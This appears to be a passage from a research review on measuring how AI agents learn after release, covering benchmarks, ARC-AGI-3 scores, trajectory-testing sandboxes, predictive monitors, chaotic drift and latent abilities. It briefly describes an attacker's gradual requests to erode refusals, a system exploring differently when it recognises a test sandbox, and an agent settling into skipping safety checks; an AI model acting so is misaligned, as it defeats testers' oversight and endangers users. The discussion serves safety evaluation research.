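A system whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. A system that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 has gained 0.05 of a possible 0.20, which is also 25%. Education researchers have used this percentage to compare physics courses whose students started at different levels.

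The formula treats losses less evenly. If experience lowers a score by 0.20, the normalized gain is −33% for a system that starts at 0.40 and −100% for one that starts at 0.80. Equal percentages can also represent gains of unequal difficulty, because the last few points on a test are often the hardest to get.

### Keeping the whole history worked best

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of models and harnesses. The simplest method kept the whole history in the model's context. In the "notepad" method, the model rewrote its notes at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracted memories and retrieved the ten most relevant, and ACE updated a playbook after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex kept one long conversation and compressed it as it grew.

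The reward column measures all systems from the same starting point, GPT-5.4 without experience. It gives the share of the gap between that starting point and the maximum that each system closed.

| Model | How it kept experience | Normalized gain | Normalized reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
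| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full context | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full context | 16.4% | 8.0% | $8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |
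| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15 |

The best system captured only about a quarter of its headroom. No dedicated memory system clearly beat keeping the full history, although Mem0 matched it on gain with GPT-5.4. ACE cost more than any other system and gained less than most. But these sequences have at most 120 problems, and an agent that works for a year will probably have to discard or compress most of its history.

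Several failures came from learning the wrong lesson. In the sales domain, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same bed, reaching 580. In the survival domain, an agent had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies but gave the same estimate for 28 groups of patients, because the current study did not record the traits that defined them.

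A system can gain a lot from experience and still perform poorly. In the survival domain, Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the lowest reward of all 12 systems but the largest gain, because it had done even worse without experience.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with experience but only once without, and their error ranges for gain don't include chance variation in the single run without experience. Over the same 120 hands of poker, GPT-5.4 without experience won between 65 and 142 times the minimum bet, depending on the harness.

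Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, with somewhat different totals. Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with full context tied for the largest gain at 24.1%, and GPT-5.4 with the notepad gained 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper. The leaderboard included no models released since the summer, so these scores probably understate what the best current systems can learn.

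### Learning a game without instructions

Newer models have taken ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet started. It puts a system into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The games require only basic knowledge of things like objects and numbers, which limits how much prior knowledge helps. The test compares how many actions the system and a person need to complete each level.

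When the test came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the score for each level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1%. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Every leading model scored below 1% overall, including GPT-5.4 at 0.26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%.

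By the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost completed the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that uses the provider's own features. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

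Scores have risen further since then. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* page with those Faisal (2026) reported in December in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. The harness made the most difference when GPT-6 Astra used little reasoning: it scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other. Someone who tested it only in the standard harness would have badly underestimated how well it could learn.

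A harness can also make a model look like a better learner than it is. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill on the first game evidently came from the harness's designers rather than from the model's own learning, which is the problem Chollet warned about.

In its provider's harness, Astra used about half as many actions on average as the median person who completed each level, and it used fewer on 96% of levels. But the test measures efficiency only by actions in the game, not by how much the model reasoned between moves or learned in training, so it covers only part of what Chollet means by priors and experience. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real work.

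Another limitation is that the test has a maximum score, which GPT-6.2 Astra has reached. Once several models are close to 100%, their scores no longer show which of them learns best or how much better they might become. ARC Prize plans a harder version for early 2027, according to Faisal. Like a list of skills, a measurement of learning ability goes out of date when a new model appears. The best score on this test rose from below 1% to 100% in eight months.

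### Gains depend on which tasks come first

The choice and order of tasks can change a result as much as the harness can. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary task sequences, which did not guarantee anything reusable, with sequences designed so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. Memory designs performed similarly on the ordinary sequences but differed more clearly on those designed for reuse. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often brought small gains and sometimes made agents worse.

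The order of tasks affects scores even when the tasks are the same. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system in *LifeMem* (2026) scored 44.13 when similar tasks came together and 39.63 when they came in random order. Holding back new experiences until five of the same kind could be stored together recovered nearly half of the difference.

One reason to measure the ability to learn is that a lesson from one kind of task can hurt performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code in several recurring families of tasks. Restricting each lesson to the family it came from raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816, with the same lessons in memory. In a larger comparison, an agent that applied every lesson everywhere did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory.

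*MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 programming tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three attempts. When agents used five different memory systems on these tasks, reviewers found 115 failed attempts in which a memory had visibly contributed to the mistake. The agents tended to copy an old solution without checking whether it suited the new task.

A measured gain is a lower bound on what a system could learn with one harness, one length of experience and one family of tasks. If an agent gains 20% over 40 database questions, it can learn at least that much from them. A better harness, more helpful material or longer use might allow much more, though the result doesn't show how far gains would accumulate. It also doesn't guarantee a 20% gain on a different sequence of tasks, from which the same agent may learn nothing or get worse.

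### One ability or many

If learning ability were a single trait, testers could measure it on harmless tasks and use the result to predict how quickly a system would learn a dangerous one. There is a precedent in psychology, where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*.

The evidence for a similar factor in these systems is weak. With full context, Sonnet 4.6 had an average gain of 25.4%, but its gains ranged from about 3% of the headroom in poker to about 71% in sales forecasting. The notepad version of Sonnet had the largest raw gain of any system in sales, but experience reduced its poker winnings by almost two-thirds, the worst loss of all.

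The per-domain results from Asawa and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how all 12 systems rank by raw gain in each of the six domains. The average correlation between two domains' rankings is about 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean unrelated orders. Across the 15 pairs of domains, the correlations range from −0.48, between survival prediction and poker, to 0.60, between radio monitoring and database queries.

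Chance accounts for some of this, because gains in poker, software and survival prediction were mostly small compared with the variation between runs, and random error pushes correlations towards zero. The 12 systems also used only five models, all from about the same period. If the comparison included a 2023 model and the best current one, the newer model would probably learn faster in nearly every domain, and a general factor might appear. That factor would help distinguish generations of models, but it might not predict which of two current systems will learn a particular skill faster.

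*EdgeBench* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that one number is enough to measure the ability to learn. ByteDance's Seed research team let models work on 134 tasks for 12 hours each and fitted a curve to each model's average score over time. Claude Opus 4.8 had an estimated ceiling of 0.55 and reached half of it in 0.8 hours. GLM 5.1 had a higher estimated ceiling, 0.63, but took 4.8 hours to reach half of it. On these curves, Opus is well ahead after 12 hours, and GLM would need more than two weeks to catch up. That estimate extends far beyond the data, but it illustrates how the time available can affect which model learns better.

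Different kinds of change also call for different ways of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight update methods, mostly on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Some methods changed only the prompt, while others trained the model's weights with reinforcement learning or with self-distillation, in which the model learns new material while staying close to its own earlier answers.

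| What changed | Test | A method that did well | A method that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation kept all three scores at or above their starting levels | Prompt rewriting lost nearly all its progress in finance after biology |
| Individual facts | Monthly versions of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning picked up new facts without a matching loss of old ones | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed |
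| Slow trends | Predicting share prices from company filings, 2015–2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years | Reinforcement learning got worse because the rewards were noisy |

In a fourth test, agents carried out chains of steps in an email app, where each step depended on the results of earlier ones. An ACE playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The same method was among the weakest in Continual Learning Bench, although with a different model and different tasks.

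No method did best at everything, and the study concludes that continual learning is "not a single capability". Most of its results come from one small model, so larger models may show a different pattern. The conclusion is also more about methods than models. An agent that could choose a suitable method for each situation might learn well in all of them, and its skill at choosing would then be a more general learning ability.

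The paired design is still useful if learning ability turns out to be many separate abilities, because testers can apply it directly to the one that worries them. They could give an agent a month of relevant material and practice on a cybersecurity task, then compare its score with that of a fresh copy. The result would be much more informative about cybersecurity than an average of results from poker and furniture sales. However, testers would need to know in advance which dangerous abilities to test, and they would have to repeat the comparison for each one.

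## The view that the course of learning should be tested and forecast

A gain measured over 40 database questions does not show what the same agent will be like after six months with a particular user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that, before release, testers put many copies of a system through long stretches of simulated experience and record how each copy changes. The testers would then use these records to predict how a copy in real use will change.

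### What testers would track

The full state of a learning system is too large to compare across systems, since it can include every stored note and every weight. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead use a behavioural profile, a much shorter description of what the system can do and what it tends to do. The tendencies, which they call propensities, include how often the system refuses dangerous requests and how honest it is. Psychologists similarly describe people by a few stable traits instead of by their genes and life histories. The trajectory is how this profile changes as the system gains experience.

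Propensities matter because a system can become more dangerous without learning to do anything new. Training can also change propensities unintentionally. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that brought up goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. Training can also improve abilities it did not target. For example, adding computer code to training data has improved models' reasoning in ordinary language. These examples come from deliberate training, but similar side effects are plausible in a system that learns from its users.

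The profile leaves out individual facts and tools. Like drift bounds, it could therefore miss the effect of a saved password.

The proposal has two aims. "Landscape characterisation" means mapping the profiles a system can reach, how likely each is in ordinary use, and how hard an attacker would have to work to produce a bad one. "Trajectory forecasting" means predicting one copy's profile some number of sessions ahead from its present state. The map is the main protection against accidental drift, because testers can sample ordinary use. Forecasting matters more against attackers, who can choose sequences of inputs that ordinary use would hardly ever produce. For example, someone might send a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring that gradually weaken a system's refusals.

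### Simulated months, with pauses for tests

Pacchiardi and colleagues call the test environment a trajectory elicitation sandbox. It would work roughly like this:

1. Testers copy the release-day system many times, with all the ways of learning it will have in use.
2. They give each copy a long series of sessions. Some sessions follow a script, so that testers can vary one condition at a time or play an attacker. In others, a simulated user reacts to what the system does, or the system chooses its own next task.
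3. The copy gets feedback from a fixed rule, a simulated person or its own review of its work, and learns from it.
4. At regular intervals, testers switch learning off, measure the profile, and then let learning continue.

Switching learning off during the tests keeps the system from learning from them. Simulated users and self-chosen tasks are necessary because an agent's work affects which tasks it gets next, and a fixed script cannot reproduce that effect. However, a system that chooses its own tasks may explore differently if it recognises the sandbox.

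Suppose testers run 300 copies of the agent that converts instrument files through a simulated month of office work, and 60 of them write a working converter. The estimated chance of gaining the ability is 20%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. This estimates the agent's potential, in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's sense, for one kind of office and one budget.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a small version of such a sandbox for agents that make trading decisions. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, has 1,800 sequences of tasks, each with five chances to learn. The agent's memories or saved skills change, but its weights stay fixed. At six points along each sequence, the researchers copied the stored material and tested the copy on tasks from which the agent could not learn. For comparison, they ran an agent that kept nothing between tasks.

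Some of the gains were narrow. SkillOpt, a method for revising saved skills, beat the non-learning agent on tasks similar to those it had practised, but did worse than that agent when the market information looked different or the opponents changed. Lin and colleagues' own method, SkillBoost, improved on both kinds of task, but only about a third as much on the altered ones. None of the methods reliably corrected a rule that had stopped being true.

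The losses were uneven. Agents practised one kind of task, learned from three unrelated kinds, and then retook the first test. SkillOpt's score dropped in about 21% of cases, slightly less often than the non-learning agent's, which dropped by chance in 24%. But when SkillOpt's score dropped, it fell by 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the non-learning agent. In the worst tenth of SkillOpt's results, the average loss was nearly nine times its overall average. A tester who ran only five paths would have a 59% chance of seeing none from the worst tenth, so a sandbox needs many paths even to describe ordinary use.

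### What 300 clean paths establish

Suppose testers run 300 independent paths and none ends badly. If the true rate of bad outcomes is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such paths end badly. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 paths with no bad outcome, and a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 bad outcomes in a product with ten million users.

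The bound holds only for experience from the same source as the test paths. If every simulated user is an office worker, the result does not cover hospitals. It also does not cover attackers, because they do not choose their inputs at random. The paths must be independent, so 300 small variations on ten scripts may provide little more evidence than ten paths. The tests must also recognise bad outcomes, and if they catch only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 2%.

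The length of the test paths matters as much as their source. If each path lasted 20 sessions, the testers have seen 6,000 sessions without a bad outcome, which puts an upper bound of about 0.05% on the risk per session. Over 200 sessions, the bound rises to about 10%. Even this weak bound assumes that session 200 is no riskier than session 2, and there is no reason to assume that about a system that keeps learning.

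### Forecasting where one copy is heading

The sandbox records can also serve as training data for a second program, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call a predictive monitor. Each training example combines a system's state at one point, the interactions that followed, and the profile testers measured afterwards. A monitor might use an agent's notes after session 10 and its planned work for the next five sessions to predict the agent's score on a cybersecurity test after session 15. The monitor doesn't need a detailed account of how the system works internally.

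Over longer periods, the monitor also has to allow for this effect. Its probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five. It should raise a warning when a path becomes hard to predict or looks like the work of an attacker.

For an early example of such a monitor, Pacchiardi and colleagues point to Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist's, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. They also pushed the model towards or away from that personality by adding a vector to its internal signals, a technique called activation steering. Their formula for the result is

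log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. The last term is the effect of steering with strength m.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The probability of the new behaviour is 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Behaviour can therefore change quite suddenly even though the evidence accumulates smoothly. A steering effect of 1 would reduce the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 9.

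The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out when fitting it. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the new personality more likely than the old one, with a correlation of 0.97. But the fit used data from across the range of N, so this did not test whether the formula can predict late behaviour from early behaviour. The work also covered average behaviour on simple choices in fairly small models, and mostly concerned a model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

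Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) made forecasts of that kind in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small models on artificial data, fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve, and predicted the rest. The best formula, which treats the model as weighing evidence for competing tasks, had a typical error of about 5% of the average value. The other three had errors of 6% to 11%. For seven released models, they fitted the curves but made no forecasts. The typical error of those fits was about 16%, and most differences between the formulas could have been due to chance.

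Researchers have also begun to forecast the effects of changes that agents make to their own code. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, gave such an agent a program that predicts how a proposed change will affect the result on each task before anyone tests it. If the program predicts a poor result, the agent gets one chance to revise the change. Every five rounds, the agent also studies the program's past errors and tries to improve it. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better on the next five changes.

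In the coding runs, new versions of the forecasting program predicted task results better than old ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 4% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the program learned something general. On a fixed set of early changes in four fields, its error fell by between 8.7% and 24.4% over a run. In mathematics grading, agents that started with a forecasting program developed on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards finished 4 percentage points more accurate on unseen problems than agents that started with a fresh one.

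These forecasts cover only one change, and the agent sees the true result straight afterwards, whereas a monitor for a personal assistant would have to forecast dozens of sessions ahead. Even one change can be difficult to forecast. In EvoPathBench, Lin and colleagues found that the checks an agent runs before saving a new skill agreed with the skill's performance on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

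### Small differences that grow

A monitor trained in a sandbox relies on similar systems having similar futures. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may fail, as it does for weather. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. On average, a small difference between two paths grows as

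difference after t sessions = starting difference × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate of growth.

Suppose λ is 0.5 per session, and testers know a system's state to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error after t sessions is then 0.001e^(0.5t), which reaches 0.1 after about 9 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely delays this by only 4.6 sessions. To forecast 50 sessions ahead with an error of 0.1, testers would have to know the starting state to about one part in a trillion.

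Some language models do show this sort of sensitivity within a single answer. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) switched off the randomness in a small reasoning model and made tiny changes to the numbers that encode its prompt. At first the changed and unchanged runs usually produced identical text and differed only in the model's internal signals. Then a single token differed and the runs separated quickly. A monitor that watched only the text would have had no warning. The smooth curve in the formula fitted these jumps poorly.

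Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found a similar pattern in the effects of rounding errors in two larger models. Most minute changes to the input had no effect on the model's final internal signals, but a few caused disproportionately large jumps. Those jumps matter most when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. Random sampling also makes runs diverge. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, repeatedly fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps. In the main setting, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35% of the time.

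All three experiments measured text or internal signals over a short run, not abilities over months of learning. Two essays can differ in every sentence and be equally good, so an agent's abilities may be much easier to forecast than its words. Similarly, climate scientists can predict average summer temperatures decades ahead, although nobody can forecast a particular day's weather that far in advance.

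Sensitivity also undermines the first aim much less than the second. The bound from 300 clean paths is on the share of paths that end badly, and it holds even if nobody can predict any single path. Testers can show that a system has a sensitive region by finding one pair of paths that diverge, but they cannot prove that it has none, because however many pairs stay close together, others they have not tested may diverge.

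### More than one place to settle

Sandbox paths can also mislead when a system has several attractors, which are regions of states that nearby paths move towards and stay in. The starting points that lead to an attractor are called its basin.

An agent could begin each task by reading three random notes from a large folder, doing what most of them recommend, and adding a note that recommends the same thing. If 20% of the notes recommend skipping a safety check, the agent skips it about 10% of the time, so the share of such notes falls towards zero. If 80% do, the agent skips it about 90% of the time, and the share rises towards 100%.

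Testers who start every copy with the first folder will almost always see the agent settle into careful work. Another thousand runs from that folder would confirm this, but would not reveal that an agent starts in a different basin if its user imports old notes of the second kind. An attacker who knows about that basin could push the agent into it once, and the bad habit would then maintain itself. Users can deepen an attractor by rewarding the behaviour that goes with it, while random events may knock a system out of a shallow one.

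Language models settle into habits when they talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They placed each reply on a numerical map where texts with similar content and style lie close together. When copies of one model debated each other, their replies ended up in a region characteristic of that model. The same pattern appeared when neither side had a position to defend, and when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with different random choices.

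Each model had a single broad region of its own, which is evidence of attractors but not of several attractors in one system. The results for mixed pairs are more worrying for a sandbox. When two different models debated, both tended to move towards the other's region. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If one model plays all the simulated users in a sandbox, it could draw every path towards the same region and make the system look more predictable than it would be with real people.

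### Building learners that are easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that how serious these obstacles are for a given system is an empirical question. They want evaluators to start building sandboxes and monitors for today's agents, and developers to use the results to design systems that are easier to test. They suggest four directions for such designs.

One is to use contractive update rules, which damp differences instead of amplifying them. If two copies receive the same input, then

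difference after the update ≤ k × difference before

for some k below 1. With k = 0.8, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01 after ten sessions. Forecasts then become more reliable over time, and all paths that receive the same inputs converge, which also removes the problem of separate basins.

The drawback is that a strictly contractive system cannot keep a lesson that its later experience does not repeat. If two copies of the instrument agent differ only in that one has the converter in its folder, and both then do the same work, contraction requires them to become alike. Either the copy with the converter loses it or the other acquires one. Developers might avoid this by damping only some differences, such as those in willingness to refuse, if they can separate these from the rest of what the system learns.

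A second direction concerns what drives a system to explore. A system that seeks novelty is more sensitive to small differences, but it visits regions that testers would otherwise miss. A system that tries to avoid surprise is steadier but may get stuck in an attractor.

The remaining two limit learning directly. With gated adaptation, a system stops accumulating experience before it reaches the point where forecasts fail. In the example with λ = 0.5, the system might pause after nine sessions so that its state can be measured again. A circuit-breaker pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer predict the path, or when the path approaches a region that the sandbox did not cover. The circuit-breaker depends on the monitor detecting these conditions in time, which would be difficult if differences stayed hidden and then suddenly grew, as they did in Jaca and colleagues' experiment.

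Kaplanski's loops suggest that ordinary choices about memory can also matter. A disturbance seldom had a lasting effect when the loop kept only recent text, but when the loop kept its whole history, a large enough disturbance usually moved it away from its original group for the rest of the run. Discarding old material may therefore make an agent more predictable, though the agent would again lose some of what it has learned.

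Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures are voluntary. Market pressure and concern for reputation may persuade some developers to adopt them, but probably not all. The proposal leaves open how regulators could require them.

### Why not rely on existing methods?

Some critics might say that developers already do this when they fine-tune models and attack them before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar but reply that developers currently ignore information about the particular setting in which a system will learn. This reply is a good defence of monitors, which follow one copy through its own history. It is less convincing for the sandbox, which one could fairly describe as elicitation with more time and more realistic experience.

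Filters on a system's inputs and outputs are another possible substitute. They would still catch plainly harmful text, but developers tune them to the released version. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, and miss kinds of failure that did not exist at release. Developers also cannot copy the older practice of testing a learner after every step, because it is practical only for programs that learn a few well-defined tasks.

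Another objection is that users can already build new agents around a released model, so it may be impossible to test them all in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this calls for better methods, and regard trajectory testing as one of them. A further objection is that it may be impossible to build a general learner without chaos or multiple attractors. They reply that only experiments of the kind they propose could settle this.

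Cost is a more immediate difficulty. Testing 300 paths in six rounds each takes 1,800 evaluations, and a new model would require new paths. EvoPathBench kept its experiment manageable by using short trading tasks and only five chances to learn, far fewer than an assistant would have in a month. Pacchiardi and colleagues would therefore combine trajectory testing with cheaper protections, including memories that people can read and channels for reporting harm, like those drug regulators use to find side effects after a medicine goes on sale.

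## Are abilities gained after release new, or were they already there?

Developers who rely on tests of one snapshot of a system assume that testers can bring out nearly the best performance the system will reach before its next test. This assumption is safest if later learning only brings out latent abilities, which the model had from the start but rarely used. Thorough elicitation would then find nearly all of them, and the best test score would be close to a ceiling on later performance. If learning creates new abilities, performance could rise well above that score, so the developer has to forecast the learning or limit it.

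Researchers have argued about this mainly for reinforcement learning and in-context learning. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, as Cursor's updates do. In-context learning matters more for current products because most of them learn through notes and documents.

### How many tries to allow

Since a model gives every possible text some tiny probability, it can in the strictest sense already produce any answer. Researchers therefore set a budget of tries. An ability is latent at a budget of k if the model, from its starting state, is likely to succeed at least once in k independent tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, then

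probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on 1% of tries has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If it solves the task on 0.1% of tries, the chance is about 23%. When all 256 tries fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the model's success rate per try is below about 1.2%. An ability that seems absent after 256 tries may therefore already be present and show up in 10,000 tries.

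Rare successes are useful only to someone who can recognise them. An attacker who wants a program to break into a test server can run 256 versions and keep the one that works. A novice with 256 laboratory protocols, one of which works, is hardly better off if each takes a week to try. If later learning raised the success rate for those protocols from 0.4% to 90%, the danger would increase greatly even though the ability was already there.

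### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. They tested both on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually went ahead when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9% at 128 tries.

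Lucky guesses do not explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 school maths problems that it solved on fewer than 5% of tries, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the training might work this way. The model learns from its own attempts, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, does not have this limitation, and Yue and colleagues found that it did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A released system that learns from a better system's answers could therefore gain more than one that learns only from its own attempts.

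The best-known reply was ProRL, a 2025 training method that runs reinforcement learning for much longer and on more kinds of task. Its developers argued that it enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with many tries. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose team included four people who had also worked on ProRL, compared ProRL's models with their base model on 3,404 questions, mostly with more than a thousand tries per question. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did.

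On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one try, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 tries. On a few other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still solved more than the base model at the largest number of tries tested. The training therefore added some new abilities, but most of the improvement came from making abilities the base model already had reliable.

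The losses may come from prolonged training on easy problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that a model trained only on problems it had initially failed in all eight practice tries scored higher than the base model at 256 tries, while training on problems the model could already solve tended to lower that score. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training that all these studies examine.) A trained model that does worse at 256 tries may therefore have learned some new things and lost others.

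### Experiments with known starting points

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model learned from its original training data, so some researchers have built artificial tasks in which they control what the model knows. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles in which the numbers were disguised. Some copies learned to work forwards from the starting number, some learned to work backwards from the result, and some learned both methods but chose between them at random.

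After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the copies that knew both methods reached at least 95% accuracy, mainly because they learned which method suited which puzzle. The copies that knew only one method never invented the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60% with the forward method and about 50% with the backward method.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters with shorter ones, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model solved none of 32 within 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in both groups within 16 tries.

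Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could check each step. The trained model had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules into one step. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model would turn "bae" straight into "a". The original training data contained no such shortcuts. The model developed them reliably only if that data had included long chains of reductions, and the same number of scattered reductions did not help.

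A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to simplify logic circuits. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that it had never seen or needed in training.

These problems were hard only because Abdulsalam and colleagues limited the length of the answer. The ordinary solution, which applies one rule at a time, did not fit within 256 tokens. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B solved 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solution did fit, so the base models could probably have solved many of the others if allowed longer answers. The models learned new shortcuts, but they may already have been able to get the right answer. Elicitation therefore needs generous limits on length and time as well as many tries.

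All these experiments used models far smaller than current frontier models, and most of the training runs were short. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce procedures that repeated sampling does not find. How often this happens in the largest models is still unknown.

### What 26 bytes can and cannot show

The 13-number update that raised an open model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91% is among the best evidence for latent ability. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. When they instead trained the same 13 numbers by having the model imitate worked solutions, the score rose only to 83%. They think this is because a model learning by imitation has to absorb every detail of the text, whereas the reward used for the first update indicates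 only which answers were right.

Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the researchers tested the untrained model. In their second experiment, they took the starting scores from another research group, and the same model rose only from 88.2% to 91.8% on the school problems. Gains on harder tests were larger, including a rise from 30% to 54.5% on one set of competition problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

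Even if nearly all of the skill was already in the weights, testers might not have found it by sampling. Eight bits can pick out one try in 256, and a 26-byte update holds 208 bits, enough to pick out one text in 2^208. So a small update could, in principle, make a model reliably do something that nobody would ever have seen it do by chance. A converter that fits in a short note may be equally hard to find without the page of known readings.

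### Recognising a task or learning it

The same dispute arises over examples in a model's context. Suppose someone shows a model four film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and asks it to label a fifth. If it succeeds, it may have learned the rule from the examples, or it may have recognised a task it knew from training. Researchers call these task learning and task recognition.

One way to tell whether a model is learning a task or only recognising it is to swap the labels in its examples, so that good reviews are "negative". A model that only recognises the task will keep giving the usual labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts experiments from 2023 in which models the size of GPT-3 could eventually follow the swapped labels but smaller ones could not. Small models still struggled in later experiments with hundreds of examples.

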